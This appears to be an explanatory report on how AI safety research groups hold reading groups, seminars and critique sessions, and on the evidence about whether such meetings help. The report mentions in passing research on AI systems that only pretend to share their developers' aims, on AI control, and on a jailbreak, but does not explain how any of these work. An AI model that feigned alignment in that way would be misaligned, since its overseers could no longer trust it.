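In the same 2021 discussion, Redwood's leaders listed keeping the organisation functional and coordinated as it scaled among their likely bottlenecks, but they still planned to double the technical staff every six months. According to Shlegeris and Greenblatt, Redwood had about six people in mid-2021, doubled on schedule by January 2022, and had roughly 20 six months later, many of them interns or part-timers. It had shrunk to four full-time staff when the first paper on AI control was under way in 2023, and for a while after that only Shlegeris and Greenblatt were left. By mid-2025 it had grown back to twelve.

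The original plan was to collect project ideas from researchers across the field and hire people to carry them out. Thomas wrote in 2021 that he didn't know what share of the technical staff needed to understand and care a lot about the risks that motivated the work, and that it might be 10% or 90%. The share makes a great difference to a team's meetings. A speaker can go straight to the experiment if 90% of the staff understand and care about the risks, but if only 10% do, somebody has to keep explaining why the experiment matters, and few people can tell whether a project has drifted from its purpose.

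Two years later he called growing too quickly Redwood's most important error. He wrote that it had strained inexperienced managers and contributed to other mistakes. Karnofsky and Cotra had warned him about it several times. He had worried that if Redwood waited until its goals were perfectly clear, it would learn more slowly and turn away people who could have contributed. He now thought this was wrong, and that Redwood had rushed partly because it had never spelled out what kind of research it meant to produce. He expected that with fewer staff, each person would get better management and more chances to develop.

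Shlegeris drew a similar lesson in 2025, that an organisation should work out what it wants to do and be good at before it hires many people. But he found the history confusing to learn from because Redwood grew fast while pursuing two lines of research that it later gave up. Nobody can tell how much of the trouble came from the number of people and how much from the work. Greenblatt attributed many of Redwood's mistakes in that period to its staff not being very good researchers yet. Some staff left because they still believed in the abandoned work. Others left because Redwood could offer no job security. After the first control paper, its leaders were thinking of closing it and joining AI companies.

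Shlegeris also regretted that Rohin Shah, who stayed at Google DeepMind, and Ethan Perez, who went to Anthropic, never joined Redwood, though both had talked seriously about it. He thought either of them would have made a larger staff work far better, partly as someone to test ideas on. Greenblatt objected that Shlegeris was imagining Perez with the knowledge Perez has now. A new colleague would have needed strong opinions, and the luck to press the right ones, to change Redwood's course in 2022. The same caution applies to meetings held for criticism, since people who are all learning the same craft can easily approve a bad plan.

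Their later projects involved far fewer people. An average of two or three people worked on the first control paper, which took about four months. Its sequel took 16 or 17 months, with people joining and leaving along the way. Greenblatt concluded that a few people who own the whole project usually finish it sooner because they spend less time waiting for one another. Staffing may not explain the whole difference, since the sequel was harder to set up and had only one person working on it full time for part of the project. A group that uses small teams like this has less need for coordination meetings, but arguably more need for meetings where someone outside the project looks at the work.

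### The UK AI Security Institute

The only public evidence about reading groups at the AI Security Institute is one sentence in its *Research Manager* advert, known from a copy on a job board. The plural "groups" suggests more than one. The sentence also mentions Friday afternoons for "deep learning", which is ambiguous. Deep learning is the technique behind modern AI, so the afternoons may have been lessons in it. But the phrase could equally mean concentrated study, in which case staff may have spent the time reading alone, with no meetings.

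It is also unclear from the advert whether the reading groups belonged to the alignment team or to the whole institute. The alignment team was new in 2025, so if the groups were its own, they can't have been going for long. They were more probably institute-wide, since they are mentioned just after a promise of mentoring from research directors across the institute, and the recruiter probably included them as something the new manager could join. The manager's listed duties are to give regular feedback, coach the team and help it grow. They don't include running a reading group, so we don't know who picked the papers.

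Geoffrey Irving, who had recruited for DeepMind's safety teams in 2022, was leading the alignment team's research by then. No public information connects the institute's reading groups with any at DeepMind, though researchers often keep their habits when they change jobs.

The AI Security Institute's more recent *Expression of Interest- Red Team*, from July 2026, offers recruits five days off for learning, an annual stipend, and money for conferences and outside collaborations. It doesn't mention reading groups or Friday afternoons, but this is not evidence that the earlier practice ended. The notice is for a different kind of job, finding weaknesses in AI systems and their safeguards, and recruiters rarely list everything a team does.

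In practice, though, one free afternoon a week adds up to about twenty working days a year, four times the five days of personal leave promised in the later notice. If everyone has the same afternoon free, a group can also meet without having to find a time. The five days are better for taking a course, but colleagues will probably take them at different times.

The AI Security Institute's Red Team has three parts, which work on misaligned models, misuse and methods of control. The institute says that the three share methods, tools and findings, and that many of the most important projects draw on all of them. It does not say in its notice how they share this work, which could be at a weekly talk, in a chat channel or between people at neighbouring desks.

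### FAR.AI and the shared offices

FAR.AI's page for the *FAR Seminar* lists 21 sessions between 14 February 2024 and 28 October 2025, or about one every four weeks. The seminar seems to have a weekly slot, because 18 of the sessions fall on a Tuesday. The gaps between listed talks range from one week, as between 19 and 26 August 2025, to months. FAR.AI may fill the slot only when it can find a speaker, or it may leave talks off the page when the speaker prefers not to advertise them. The page listed no later sessions as of July 2026, so the series may have stopped, or FAR.AI may have stopped updating the page.

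The talks range from technical research to policy and campaigning. Those in August 2025 covered a proposed treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, the European Union's code of practice for AI companies, and, in a talk by Gillian Hadfield, what the alignment of human beings can teach researchers about AI. That autumn, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center spoke on estimating very low probabilities, and Jesse Hoogland spoke on a mathematical theory of how models learn. At least five of the 21 talks were about policy or campaigning. This mix makes sense in a building where people have different jobs, though a team that did only technical work would be unlikely to choose it.

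The speakers include some of the field's best-known people, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Evan Hubinger, whose team reviews Anthropic's risk reports, spoke in July 2024 about AI systems that only pretend to share their developers' aims. A shared office helps most with attracting speakers like these. A visitor who may not cross the bay to address eight people will probably do it for forty, and one organiser can invite speakers for everybody. Sharing also makes internal speakers easier to find. In a group of ten with a weekly talk, each member would have to speak about five times a year. If five groups of that size shared the series, each person would speak about once a year.

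FAR.AI hasn't explained how it divides this work among the organisations in its office, so the arithmetic only illustrates why sharing is attractive. But sharing also means that the speaker has to explain more, because people from other organisations don't know the team's past results, and that the team can't use the session to discuss anything it wants to keep private.

Redwood ran another shared office in Berkeley, called Constellation. Thomas said that about a third of the roughly $20 million Redwood had received was for running it. ARC Evals worked there while it was getting started and was glad not to have to find its own premises. Staff of Open Philanthropy, whose funding many of the other people there depended on, also used the office.

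That mixture may have affected conversation. The anonymous critics of 2023 reported that more than ten people, about half of them members of the office, had felt pressure to conform or defer to senior figures, for example over lunch. The critics protected their informants' identities, so nobody else can check how serious this was. The ARC Evals researcher who had praised the bootcamp said she had never felt any need to defer at Constellation, but added that she was happy to hold her ground and sometimes didn't notice things that bothered other people. Both reports could easily be true, because a junior researcher who hopes for a grant next year has more to lose by disagreeing than an established one does.

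### How the groups compare

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for hidden aims, advertises its culture but does not mention a regular research meeting. *Careers at Apollo* lists a "strong feedback culture" among the company's values and company-wide retreats among its benefits. Most staff work in London or San Francisco and come to the office regularly, because Apollo finds that people collaborate best in person. It also provides lunch and dinner, and its staff regularly speak at training programmes run by others. These practices make discussion easy, but they do not show that staff discuss papers or drafts at a set time.

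The table sets these groups beside GovAI, whose advert names its meetings and says who would organise them.

| Group | Size | Format on record | Leader | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 12 full-time staff in mid-2025 | Replies to lab notes; bootcamps in 2021 and 2022–23 | Unknown for any regular meeting | Staff recollections, but no schedule |
| AI Security Institute | About 50 technical staff, by a 2025 estimate | Reading groups and Friday afternoons in 2025 | Unknown | One sentence in an advert |
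| FAR.AI | Several organisations in one office | Seminar with one speaker, nominally weekly | Organiser unknown | Speakers, titles and dates |
| GovAI | About 15 researchers when it advertised | Work-in-progress sessions and seminars | Research manager | Names of the formats |
| Apollo Research | Unknown | Retreats | Unknown | General statements about culture |

The column for leaders has the most gaps. Even for FAR.AI, outsiders can look up who spoke on a given Tuesday but not who invited the speaker or moderated the discussion. GovAI is the exception because it described the role when hiring for it.

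Size explains little about these differences, because the kinds of evidence available for each group differ so much. Redwood is small, and two of its researchers spent an afternoon discussing its past. The institute is several times larger and part of a government, and its only relevant sentence was written to recruit a manager. The table therefore doesn't show that small groups prefer notes and large ones prefer reading groups.

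Safety teams may also share research with trusted colleagues elsewhere before they make it public. Shlegeris recalled that in late 2021 Anthropic's interpretability researchers shared a good deal of unpublished work with Redwood, including material that later became one of the Anthropic team's best-known papers. Redwood then decided to put much of its effort into interpretability.

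## How is a session run, and who leads it?

No AI company is known to have published the agenda of an internal safety seminar or reading group. Most written accounts of how to run a session come from university teachers, students and organisers of public paper clubs. The *Alignment Research Field Guide* comes closest to a safety team's own practice, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drew on how its researchers talk to one another. MIRI wrote the guide, published by early 2019, for volunteer groups outside the institute. These accounts show how a session can work, but they are not evidence of what company teams do.

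### A paper read beforehand

In an ordinary reading group, everyone has to prepare. *How to Run a Weekly Paper Club* (Yan, 2024) describes a public club that had met weekly for 18 months to discuss papers, mostly on language models. Yan reads for about an hour at the weekend and estimates that skipping the reading loses at least 80% of the value of the discussion. At the meeting, a volunteer walks the group through the paper for about 45 minutes, stopping for quick questions, and 15 minutes remain for open discussion. The long walk-through keeps the session useful when some members haven't read the paper, but it must bore some of those who have. A team that trusts its members to read beforehand could spend 15 minutes on the walk-through and 45 on discussion.

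People often come to a session without having read the text. An organiser of biosecurity reading groups in California has described a typical bad session in which six people sit down, two have skimmed the text, two haven't opened it, and somebody asks what surprised everyone. The organiser's remedy is to give each person a small job that's hard to do without reading at least some of the text, such as summarising it in three to five minutes, choosing a passage to argue about, or looking up a confusing term.

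*Role-Playing Seminar* (Raffel and Jacobson, 2021) describes a format the two used in their graduate courses. Each student reads the week's paper in one of seven roles and changes role the next time. A "reviewer" decides whether a conference should accept the paper, an "archaeologist" finds one older paper that influenced it and one newer paper that cites it, and a "hacker" programs a small version of the method. If the reviewers all agree, the instructor can argue the other side. Raffel and Jacobson were struck by the depth of the analysis, but they were judging their own courses, and the students had chosen to take them.

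Two of the roles caused trouble. The hacker's job took so long that students wanted to know weeks ahead when their turn would come. The student assessing a paper's effect on society tended to describe the same harms whatever the paper was about, often in what Raffel and Jacobson call "Terminator-style scenarios". A safety team that asked one member each week how the paper bears on catastrophic risk might also get the same answer every week. It would probably do better to ask which of its planned experiments the paper should change.

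Presentations by role can also take up the whole session. *Discussion class format* describes a course that borrowed the design and gives each presenter about seven minutes, plus three for questions. Six presenters would fill an hour, leaving no time for general discussion.

### Silent reading, then discussion

A group can also stop relying on homework. According to *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*, student groups at Harvard and MIT adapted an introductory alignment course so that members did all the core reading in the room. At each of eight two-hour meetings, they read a text in silence, discussed it and went on to the next. Few texts took longer than 20 minutes.

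Only the facilitator has to prepare, mainly by deciding how long to spend on each text and which to drop if time runs short. Everyone else just has to turn up and concentrate. The slower readers took about one and a half times as long as the faster ones, so the group needs half an hour for a text that a fast reader finishes in 20 minutes. The organisers printed extra readings for people who finished early. They also encouraged facilitators to cut discussions off, unless one was going well enough to be more valuable than the next text.

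Harvard's group had tried take-home reading the previous spring, and its organisers thought the new format worked better. Members seemed to understand more, perhaps because they could ask about basic confusions as soon as they arose. Survey respondents rated the programme 8.6 out of 10, but about 40% of participants had dropped out and only about 65% answered the final survey, so the rating comes mostly from people who liked the programme enough to stay.

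The organisers did not know whether the format would work online. Boston groups that later advertised *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online* used it only for their two-hour in-person meetings. They asked online participants to read for about an hour before a one-hour call.

The format works badly for long papers. A February 2025 agenda for a student alignment group, *AI, AGI, AI Safety*, sets aside 30 minutes for a single essay, "The Superintelligent Will", and a technical paper with appendices could take the whole afternoon. A team could instead read only the description of the main experiment and the limitations section, stopping to talk every five or ten minutes, but it would then be judging the paper only on the parts someone had selected.

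### A talk with questions

When one person presents, the presenter does most of the preparation. Members of the California biosecurity group spent between 4 and 20 hours preparing short talks, while the audience at a talk may only glance at the section headings. This makes a talk the easiest format to attend in a busy week. The programme for Inversion Lab's *AI Safety Readings*, an academic group that meets on Mondays, lists a different presenter for each of its first four sessions of 2026, so nobody had to prepare two talks in a month.

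Raffel and Jacobson had abandoned this format because students stopped paying attention in the weeks when they weren't presenting. Some teachers respond by making everyone ask a question, but students learn that "How efficient is this method?" fits almost any paper, including one they haven't read. Presenters notice that nobody is listening closely and put less effort into their talks. Grades probably made this worse in classrooms, but colleagues may also ask empty questions when they're tired.

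A shorter talk helps. One weekly university group on machine learning, which ran through 2024 and 2025, asked its discussants to speak for only 20 to 30 minutes, at a level a second-year doctoral student could follow. The discussants chose a few papers from a longer list, looked for gaps and connections, and formulated open problems for the group. A presenter who has to end on an open problem can't just read out the abstract, and the audience has something to work on.

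Yan's club records the walk-through but not the questions, so that people feel free to mention what they have learned on the job. Leaving out the questions also gives members a reason to come instead of watching later.

### Criticism of unfinished work

MIRI's guide is the only one of these that discusses unfinished ideas at length. In MIRI's experience, a research conversation goes best when two people do most of the talking in any five-minute stretch. The "transmitter" tries to convey an idea, and the "receiver" tries to understand it. The transmitter can arrive with only a question or a half-formed argument, so almost all the work happens during the conversation.

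The receiver begins by repeating the idea in different words, or by drawing it on a whiteboard for the transmitter to correct. MIRI warns receivers not to mistake an unfamiliar idea for one they already know. It suggests finding at least two interpretations and asking a question to find out which one is meant. The receiver then works out what would follow if the idea were right, which can expose an absurd consequence without anyone having to attack the idea. MIRI says the receiver should look for ways to make the proposal fail only once it is clear.

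While two people talk, the audience should speak less than 10% of the words, mostly to point out where the pair are misunderstanding each other. If six people watch a pair for 40 minutes, they share at most about four minutes of speaking time. MIRI therefore suggests splitting a meeting of more than four people into smaller groups, which talk for 45 minutes and then reconvene for a few minutes to compare notes.

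A session can fail if critics start too soon, because the speaker then defends a clumsy first wording instead of working out the idea. It can also fail if the group is so supportive that it never criticizes the idea. A facilitator can guard against both by announcing when to move from working out the idea to criticizing it. MIRI calls its social advice "half-baked" and asks readers to treat it as true in spirit but false in detail.

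The guide also suits theory better than experiments. MIRI's researchers were mostly trying to turn vague intuitions into mathematics, where a wrong idea wastes an afternoon. Someone about to spend a large computing budget needs hostile questions sooner, and should bring a few raw outputs from the model as well as a graph of averages. It would also help to tell colleagues which decision is still open, since their criticism comes too late if the run will go ahead regardless.

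MIRI wants fewer than half of a group's meetings, and ideally fewer than a third, to focus on existing texts. This makes sense for volunteers who might otherwise keep studying and never try a problem themselves. Employees of a safety team do their own research all week, so it's much less clear that they should limit their reading this way.

### Choosing the text

Raffel let his students vote on papers from a long list, and the class read those with the most votes. He later decided this was a mistake because some of the chosen papers largely repeated one another. Each voter picks attractive papers, but nobody is responsible for whether they make a good set. Jacobson chose the list himself, and both now think this is better. A single curator can put papers in a sensible order and leave out duplicates, but the group also misses whatever the curator doesn't know about or doesn't like.

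The reading group at MIT CSAIL votes on the theme instead. Each of the three themes it completed between February and June 2026 lasted four sessions. For the one on metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking, members began with a classic psychology paper on how poorly people explain their own behaviour. They then read two papers on whether language models can report on their own internal states, followed by a review of the human research. By the third week they could compare the results on models with the earlier findings on people. An important new paper may have to wait a month under this system, though the group did fit in one unrelated speaker between themes.

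Under a rotation, the next presenter chooses the paper. Yan's club allows any paper within its general subject. Presenters probably prepare better when they pick something they want to understand, and a rotation also brings in papers that a curator would not have considered. But successive papers may be unrelated, and a new member may pick something safe.

UVic AI Club's *AI Ethics Reading Group* once spent a session choosing what to read. Each member skimmed a few texts beforehand and pitched them, and the group decided which to read in full the following week. This takes up a meeting, but everybody leaves with a rough idea of several papers and a reason to read one. For a safety team, the best compromise is probably to vote on a theme, ask one person to draft a list of four readings, and let each presenter replace a paper with a better one.

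### Choosing the facilitator

MIRI tells new groups to elect a president at their first large meeting. The president may have little to do, but somebody needs the authority to settle the agenda and bring people back to the subject. MIRI also suggests choosing who will lead the next meeting ahead of time, so that person has a reason to prepare and show up. Newcomers can work up to leading, perhaps with a ten-minute talk at their third meeting and responsibility for the agenda at about their fifth. Yan's club finds next week's volunteer at the start of each session, and its regulars each take a turn about every two months.

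MIT CSAIL lists nine discussions among members for the first half of 2026, and only three have a named leader. Someone may well have led the other six without being named, or the members may know each other well enough not to need a leader.

In a team of employees, the manager can easily end up leading every session by default. No safety team has publicly described what happens then, so the likely effects given here are inferred from reasoning and similar cases. People address their answers to whoever chairs. If that person also decides on their projects and promotions, they have a reason to sound competent, and admitting confusion gets harder. Discussion of somebody else's paper can drift into progress reports on the team's own work. Nobody else learns to run a session, and meetings stop when the manager is travelling.

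A manager who stays silent withholds knowledge that the others came for. Raffel tried so hard to keep his class egalitarian that students told him at the end they wished they had heard his opinion of the papers more often, since he was the most experienced person in the room. The sensible arrangement is for the manager to attend, present in turn, and give an opinion after the others have given theirs. A leader with as much influence over priorities as Rohin Shah has at Google DeepMind could, by speaking first, miss what the others would have said.

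A manager can organise the series without chairing the sessions. The organiser has to book the room and chase the next presenter, and a junior member will find it awkward to chase a senior one.

### A 60-minute session for eight people

Suppose a team of eight wants to discuss the June 2026 method by Kevin Der and two colleagues at Anthropic for finding the features that matter over a whole turn of a conversation. Its results were mixed. An AI judge preferred the new features as a complete description 77% of the time, but it picked the right turn from ten less often with the new features (74%) than with the old ones (95%).

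One member is the discussant, another facilitates and a third takes notes. The manager does none of these jobs this week. Two days before, the discussant tells everyone which sections to read, which should take about an hour, and sends three questions:

1. What might the judge have preferred about the new descriptions, apart from their completeness? If they were longer or easier to read, the 77% could mean very little.
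2. Why do the new features do worse at picking out a turn? Guessing would succeed 10% of the time, so both sets carry a lot of information, but the new ones lead to about five times as many errors. Perhaps they capture the general subject of a turn and lose the details that distinguish it from similar turns.
3. What would this team use them for? Somebody summarising long conversations might accept the loss of detail, but somebody searching for the one turn in which a model misbehaved probably could not.

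| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Everyone writes down one result they believe and one they doubt |
| 5–15 | The discussant explains the method and the two tests |
| 15–20 | Members ask questions of fact only |
| 20–35 | Two groups of four discuss the first and second questions, one each |
| 35–50 | Each group reports for two minutes, then everyone argues, the manager last |
| 50–57 | The team answers the third question and decides whether to try anything |
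| 57–60 | The note-taker reads out the record, and the next discussant names a paper |

Five minutes of writing gets the quieter members to put down an opinion before the confident ones have spoken. Splitting the team into smaller groups also gives people more chance to talk. In 15 minutes, each person could speak for nearly four minutes in a group of four, but for less than two in a group of eight. The facilitator's hardest job is to end the factual questions on time, because people are comfortable with them and they can easily fill the hour.

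The record should fit on one page. It lists the paper and the version the team read, gives the main claim in a sentence, and includes the best objection and whether anyone answered it. It also gives the next step, who will do it, and by when. In this case, the team might decide to give the judge both sets of features at once. If the judge then picked out the right turn more than 95% of the time, the new features would be adding something the old ones lack. The record leaves out who said what, since people speak more carefully when a colleague is writing down their mistakes. Someone who joins the team six months later can then see why it did or didn't adopt the method.

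An eight-person session takes 19 hours of the team's time if the discussant prepares for four hours, the other seven read for one hour each, and the meeting lasts an hour. That is a good reason to skip a week when nobody has found a paper worth discussing.

### Language models as reading aids

To spend less time selecting and reading papers, a team can give some of that work to a language model. The first-hand accounts of this from 2025 and 2026 come from university researchers, hospital staff, a software company and people following AI safety on their own, and none are from safety teams.

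*PaperPing* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI agent that recommends papers in research groups' chat channels and explains how each relates to what members have shared before. The agent ran in 18 channels for at least three months and reached more than 500 researchers. Eleven of the channels were still using it more than six months after the study. Participants said it found papers their colleagues had missed, but only a quarter reported often engaging with its suggestions, compared with half for suggestions from people. One participant would read anything recommended by a colleague who knew the project, but checked the agent's choices before reading them. The agent also didn't get groups talking about papers if they weren't already in the habit.

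Another test suggests why. *Omakase* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Gemini in January 2026 with two descriptions of a finished project, one from a few weeks after it began and one from a few weeks before its paper was submitted. The assistants suggested papers that suited the early stage but failed to find the more specific ones that usually help later. Gemini also invented a paper. Newer models may well do better, but a safety team deep in a project also needs specific suggestions.

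*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) describes a database of close to 4,000 papers that a former trader, new to the field, had Claude build. The search began with about 350 papers and added others that cited at least three of them, if Claude was confident that they were about safety. Claude then summarised and tagged each paper. Commenters objected that the database misses work published outside the usual archives, including forum posts and the monthly notes of Anthropic's interpretability team. The former trader accepted the point about posts and began working on a way to add them. He or she also warned readers not to rely much on Claude's novelty scores.

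The website *The Guardrail* uses a Gemini model to rank the ten most significant new safety papers each week. Its builder concedes that the model "isn't perfect" as a judge. Even if the ranking were perfect, a group that reads one paper a week would still have to choose from the ten, and the model can't pick the paper most relevant to next month's experiment unless someone gives it that information.

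Summaries written by language models can also make a paper's conclusions too broad. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a summary as too broad if, for example, it turned a result about the people in one study into a statement about people in general. In a comparison with summaries by human experts, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing such broad conclusions. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made them overgeneralize more. The newest of these models were tested in March 2025, and even then the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect, so the figure is a poor guide to current systems. It is still worth a discussant spending two minutes checking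 a summary's claims against the paper, because "the method caught lying in the two models tested" can easily become "the method catches lying".

One objection to AI summaries is that people learn to judge papers by reading them, which would still be true if the models were more accurate. *Friction maxxing in school*, published in The Transmitter, argues that undergraduates should dissect papers themselves instead of asking ChatGPT for a summary. The argument is strongest for newcomers. Somebody who has read 500 papers on interpretability probably loses little by skimming a summary of the next one, unless the meeting is meant to find the paper's flaws.

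Private summaries can also leave a group with less in common. In *LLM-Assisted Paper Reading*, Galke Poech (2026) had groups of students use language models to extract the main points of different papers and then judge the output in front of the class. The students were impressed by how much faster they could read, but noticed that the models were too agreeable. They also said they learned a lot about their own paper but little about the others.

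Something similar happened among professional researchers at Microsoft. Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, gave three four-person teams 100 minutes and several AI tools to produce a paper. All three teams struggled to absorb what the tools generated, and one participant called AI a multiplier "for personal work, not team work". Observers logged 33 exchanges with the tools and recorded the team's decision for only six of them. The observers may have been too busy to note the rest, and writing a paper on a tight deadline is very different from calmly discussing one. But eight people who each arrive with a private summary could have the same trouble, because nobody can tell whether a disagreement comes from the paper or from the summaries. If a team uses a summary, everyone should have the same one, with the paper open beside it.

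Neurology residents at UCLA have used language models during journal club meetings without preparing beforehand. Elting, Solano and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Critical Appraisal to Residents With an Artificial Intelligence-Integrated No-Prep Journal Club*, observed four monthly meetings and interviewed nine residents. The residents' prompts varied in quality and did not clearly improve. Some residents found the tools useful. Others worried that they were handing over their own thinking, and they did not trust the answers until a senior doctor had put them in context, so the format still depended on an expert in the room. Elting and colleagues suggest that future courses teach people to appraise a study unaided before using a model.

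## Do these meetings improve research?

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether reading groups, seminars or work-in-progress meetings improve an AI safety team's research. Such a study would be hard to run because there are few teams, good research can take years to recognise, and managers who believe in the meetings are unlikely to cancel a random half of them for comparison.

The closest evidence comes from studies of trainee doctors, molecular biologists and students in psychology experiments. It gives fairly good reason to think that journal clubs teach people about research methods, and that colleagues often change a scientist's interpretation of a puzzling result. It also shows that a group can easily discuss a question without hearing what only one member knows.

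### Journal clubs in medicine

Most research on journal clubs is about residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty. A systematic review of this research by Ebbert, Montori and Schultz found only seven studies that met its criteria, and only one was a randomised trial. In that trial, by Linzer, residents who could attend a journal club reported better reading habits than those who could not, according to *Model for implementation of a modern journal club in medical physics residency*. They also gained clinical knowledge and used the medical literature more in their work. But they did not get better at judging how far to trust a study (critical appraisal), which is the skill most people would expect a journal club to teach.

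Harris and colleagues reviewed 18 studies in 2011 and found nearly the opposite pattern. According to *From Learning to Decision-Making*, only five of the eleven studies that looked at reading habits reported an improvement, while five of seven reported higher scores on tests of critical appraisal, and five of seven reported that members were better able to use what they had read. The clubs differed too much for Harris and colleagues to combine the results easily, and counting studies gives a small one the same weight as a large one.

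The most consistent but least impressive result in that review is that confidence in critical appraisal rose in all seven studies that measured it. *Planning and executing orthopedic journal clubs* reports that residents' own ratings of their skills improve more than their test results do. It also describes a Cochrane review by Parkes and colleagues, who concluded from a small number of studies that journal clubs probably do improve knowledge of statistics and epidemiology.

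Members' own opinions are weak evidence of whether a club helps them, as two medical clubs show. In *Peer Mentoring at the Uganda Cancer Institute*, 36 of the 44 people who had attended a monthly club believed that it helped them read papers more skilfully, but nobody tested whether it had. In *Implementing a successful journal club in an anesthesiology residency program*, residents felt more confident after a year of monthly meetings. But attendance had fallen from 35 at the first meeting to 22 a year later, and those who found the club useless had presumably stopped coming. A year of hospital training would also have made most residents more confident even without the club.

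Almost nobody has checked whether any of this changes how doctors treat patients. *What Are the Effects of Teaching Evidence-Based Health Care (EBHC)?* summarizes the systematic reviews of such teaching, including journal clubs. None of the reviews had found a study that reported outcomes in practice. Even the gains in knowledge and skill were mostly short-term. The one study that followed up an improvement in how health workers framed their questions found that it had disappeared after a year.

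The gains in knowledge probably carry over to newcomers on a safety team, especially those from other fields. Better reading habits matter less to people who already read papers for a living. The bigger difference is that doctors mostly need to apply published results, whereas a safety team has to produce new ones. Even clear evidence that journal clubs helped patients would therefore be only weak evidence that a reading group leads to better experiments.

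The medical results may also understate what a good group can do, because people are unlikely to learn critical appraisal from a traditional journal club. According to *Exploring the perspectives of allied health practitioners*, the presenter in a traditional club picks an article more or less at random and summarises its conclusions. Most presenters don't assess the study's quality, and the group seldom returns to the article afterwards.

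### Laboratory meetings

Work-in-progress meetings have a closer counterpart in science. In *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar described a year he spent in four molecular biology laboratories at a large American university. Each laboratory met weekly to hear a member present recent results. Dunbar interviewed the presenters beforehand about what they thought their data meant and what they would do next, recorded the meeting, and interviewed them again to see what had changed. He followed 19 research projects this way.

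In one immunology laboratory, he and his student Lisa Baker analysed how people at four meetings responded to surprises. The presenters reported 22 expected results, 18 unexpected ones, and 30 from exploratory experiments where they had made no prediction. Other members had 23 exchanges about the expected results and 176 about the unexpected ones, or roughly one for each expected result and ten for each surprise. Twelve of the 18 surprises led someone to propose a new hypothesis, including eight of the ten that contradicted the presenter's existing hypothesis.

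Like their colleagues, the presenters spent more time reasoning about unexpected results than expected ones and rarely tried to explain them away, so they didn't need colleagues to point out the surprises. Colleagues contributed other interpretations of the data, which people find hard to produce alone. In a talk at a laboratory that studied HIV, a postdoctoral researcher drew eleven general conclusions from five sets of findings. The audience narrowed, widened, replaced or rejected seven of them. Dunbar wrote that people challenged conclusions in this way in all four laboratories, though he gave a count only for this talk.

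He also recorded a discovery as it happened. A postdoctoral researcher had expected the immune cells that cause a heart disease to go to the heart, and the cells that cause a joint disease to go to the joints. Instead, he found both kinds in both places. The director asked how this had happened, and the researcher said he didn't know. The director then asked, more narrowly, what the two kinds of cell had in common that could let them into the heart. The researcher remembered a colleague's experiments, and the group began to build an explanation. Their first attempt left some of the data unexplained, so they tried again and proposed that one mechanism lets the cells into an organ and another starts the disease. Everyone had assumed a single mechanism.

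Colleagues could help because they already knew a lot about the work. At 16 meetings, scientists used 99 analogies to explain ideas, form hypotheses or plan experiments, and only two came from outside biology. Of the 31 times they recalled a specific earlier case involving the same organism, 22 were experiments from their own laboratory. An audience from outside the laboratory would not know most of those experiments. This is good evidence that shared context helps, at least when a group is trying to interpret new data.

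Dunbar's study is weak evidence that holding meetings makes a laboratory more productive. He chose four laboratories with world-famous leaders, and all of them held weekly meetings, so he had no laboratory without meetings for comparison. Some of the projects he followed got nowhere. He also counted how often colleagues changed a conclusion, not how often they improved it, and some of the seven changes at the HIV talk may have been mistakes.

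More than half of the experiments that biologists discussed in Dunbar's later recordings had unexpected results, Times Higher Education reported. Safety researchers often get surprising results too, as Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey did when they examined a failed jailbreak at Anthropic. A meeting could plausibly help a safety researcher in the same way, because colleagues could offer explanations that the researcher hadn't thought of.

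A biologist may wait weeks for the next experiment, so an hour spent choosing it adds little delay. A safety researcher can often test an idea on a small model the same afternoon, and may learn more from that than from a debate. Large training runs are more like biology experiments because a team can't easily repeat them. Biologists also have established ways to find useful comparisons, such as searching a database for similar genes. Researchers who find a strange pattern inside a language model usually have fewer ways to do this, so a colleague who remembers a similar case is more valuable, but a wrong analogy is also harder to detect.

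### What only one member knows

Colleagues can help only if they mention what they know. Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile, in which the group as a whole has enough information to find the best option, but what each member knows points to a worse one. In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), university students read about three candidates for student president and then chose one in groups of four. Candidate A had the most good points. In some groups every member read all the information, while in others each member read only part of it. The table, which leaves out neutral facts, shows one of the two ways the experimenters divided the information.

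| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 8 good points, 4 bad | 4 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 4 bad |
| What each member read | 2 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 1 bad | 1 good, 1 bad |

Each of the four members had a different pair of A's eight good points, so together they had them all. The experimenters had warned everyone that their colleagues might have information they lacked. Yet only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information chose A, compared with 83% of the 18 groups in which everyone had read everything. In the version shown in the table, support for B rose during the discussion, from 61% of members to 75%. The seven groups with divided information that chose A had each started with at least two members who preferred it.

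Stasser and Titus offered two reasons. People tend to mention facts that support the candidate they already like, and a fact that everyone knows has more chances of coming up. Suppose each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, independently of the others. A fact known to only one member then has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact known to all four comes up unless they all leave it out, which gives it a chance of 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

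Later studies have mostly confirmed the result. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 of them in a 2012 meta-analysis and found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups with full information, as reported in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024). *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the same meta-analysis, groups that brought out more of their members' unique information tended to make better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The share of the discussion spent on such information was more weakly related to decision quality, with a correlation of 0.25. Mentioning a fact at all seems to matter more than discussing it at length.

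A few years earlier, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's *Information Sharing and Team Performance* had combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. It also found that teams that shared more information performed better on every type of task it compared.

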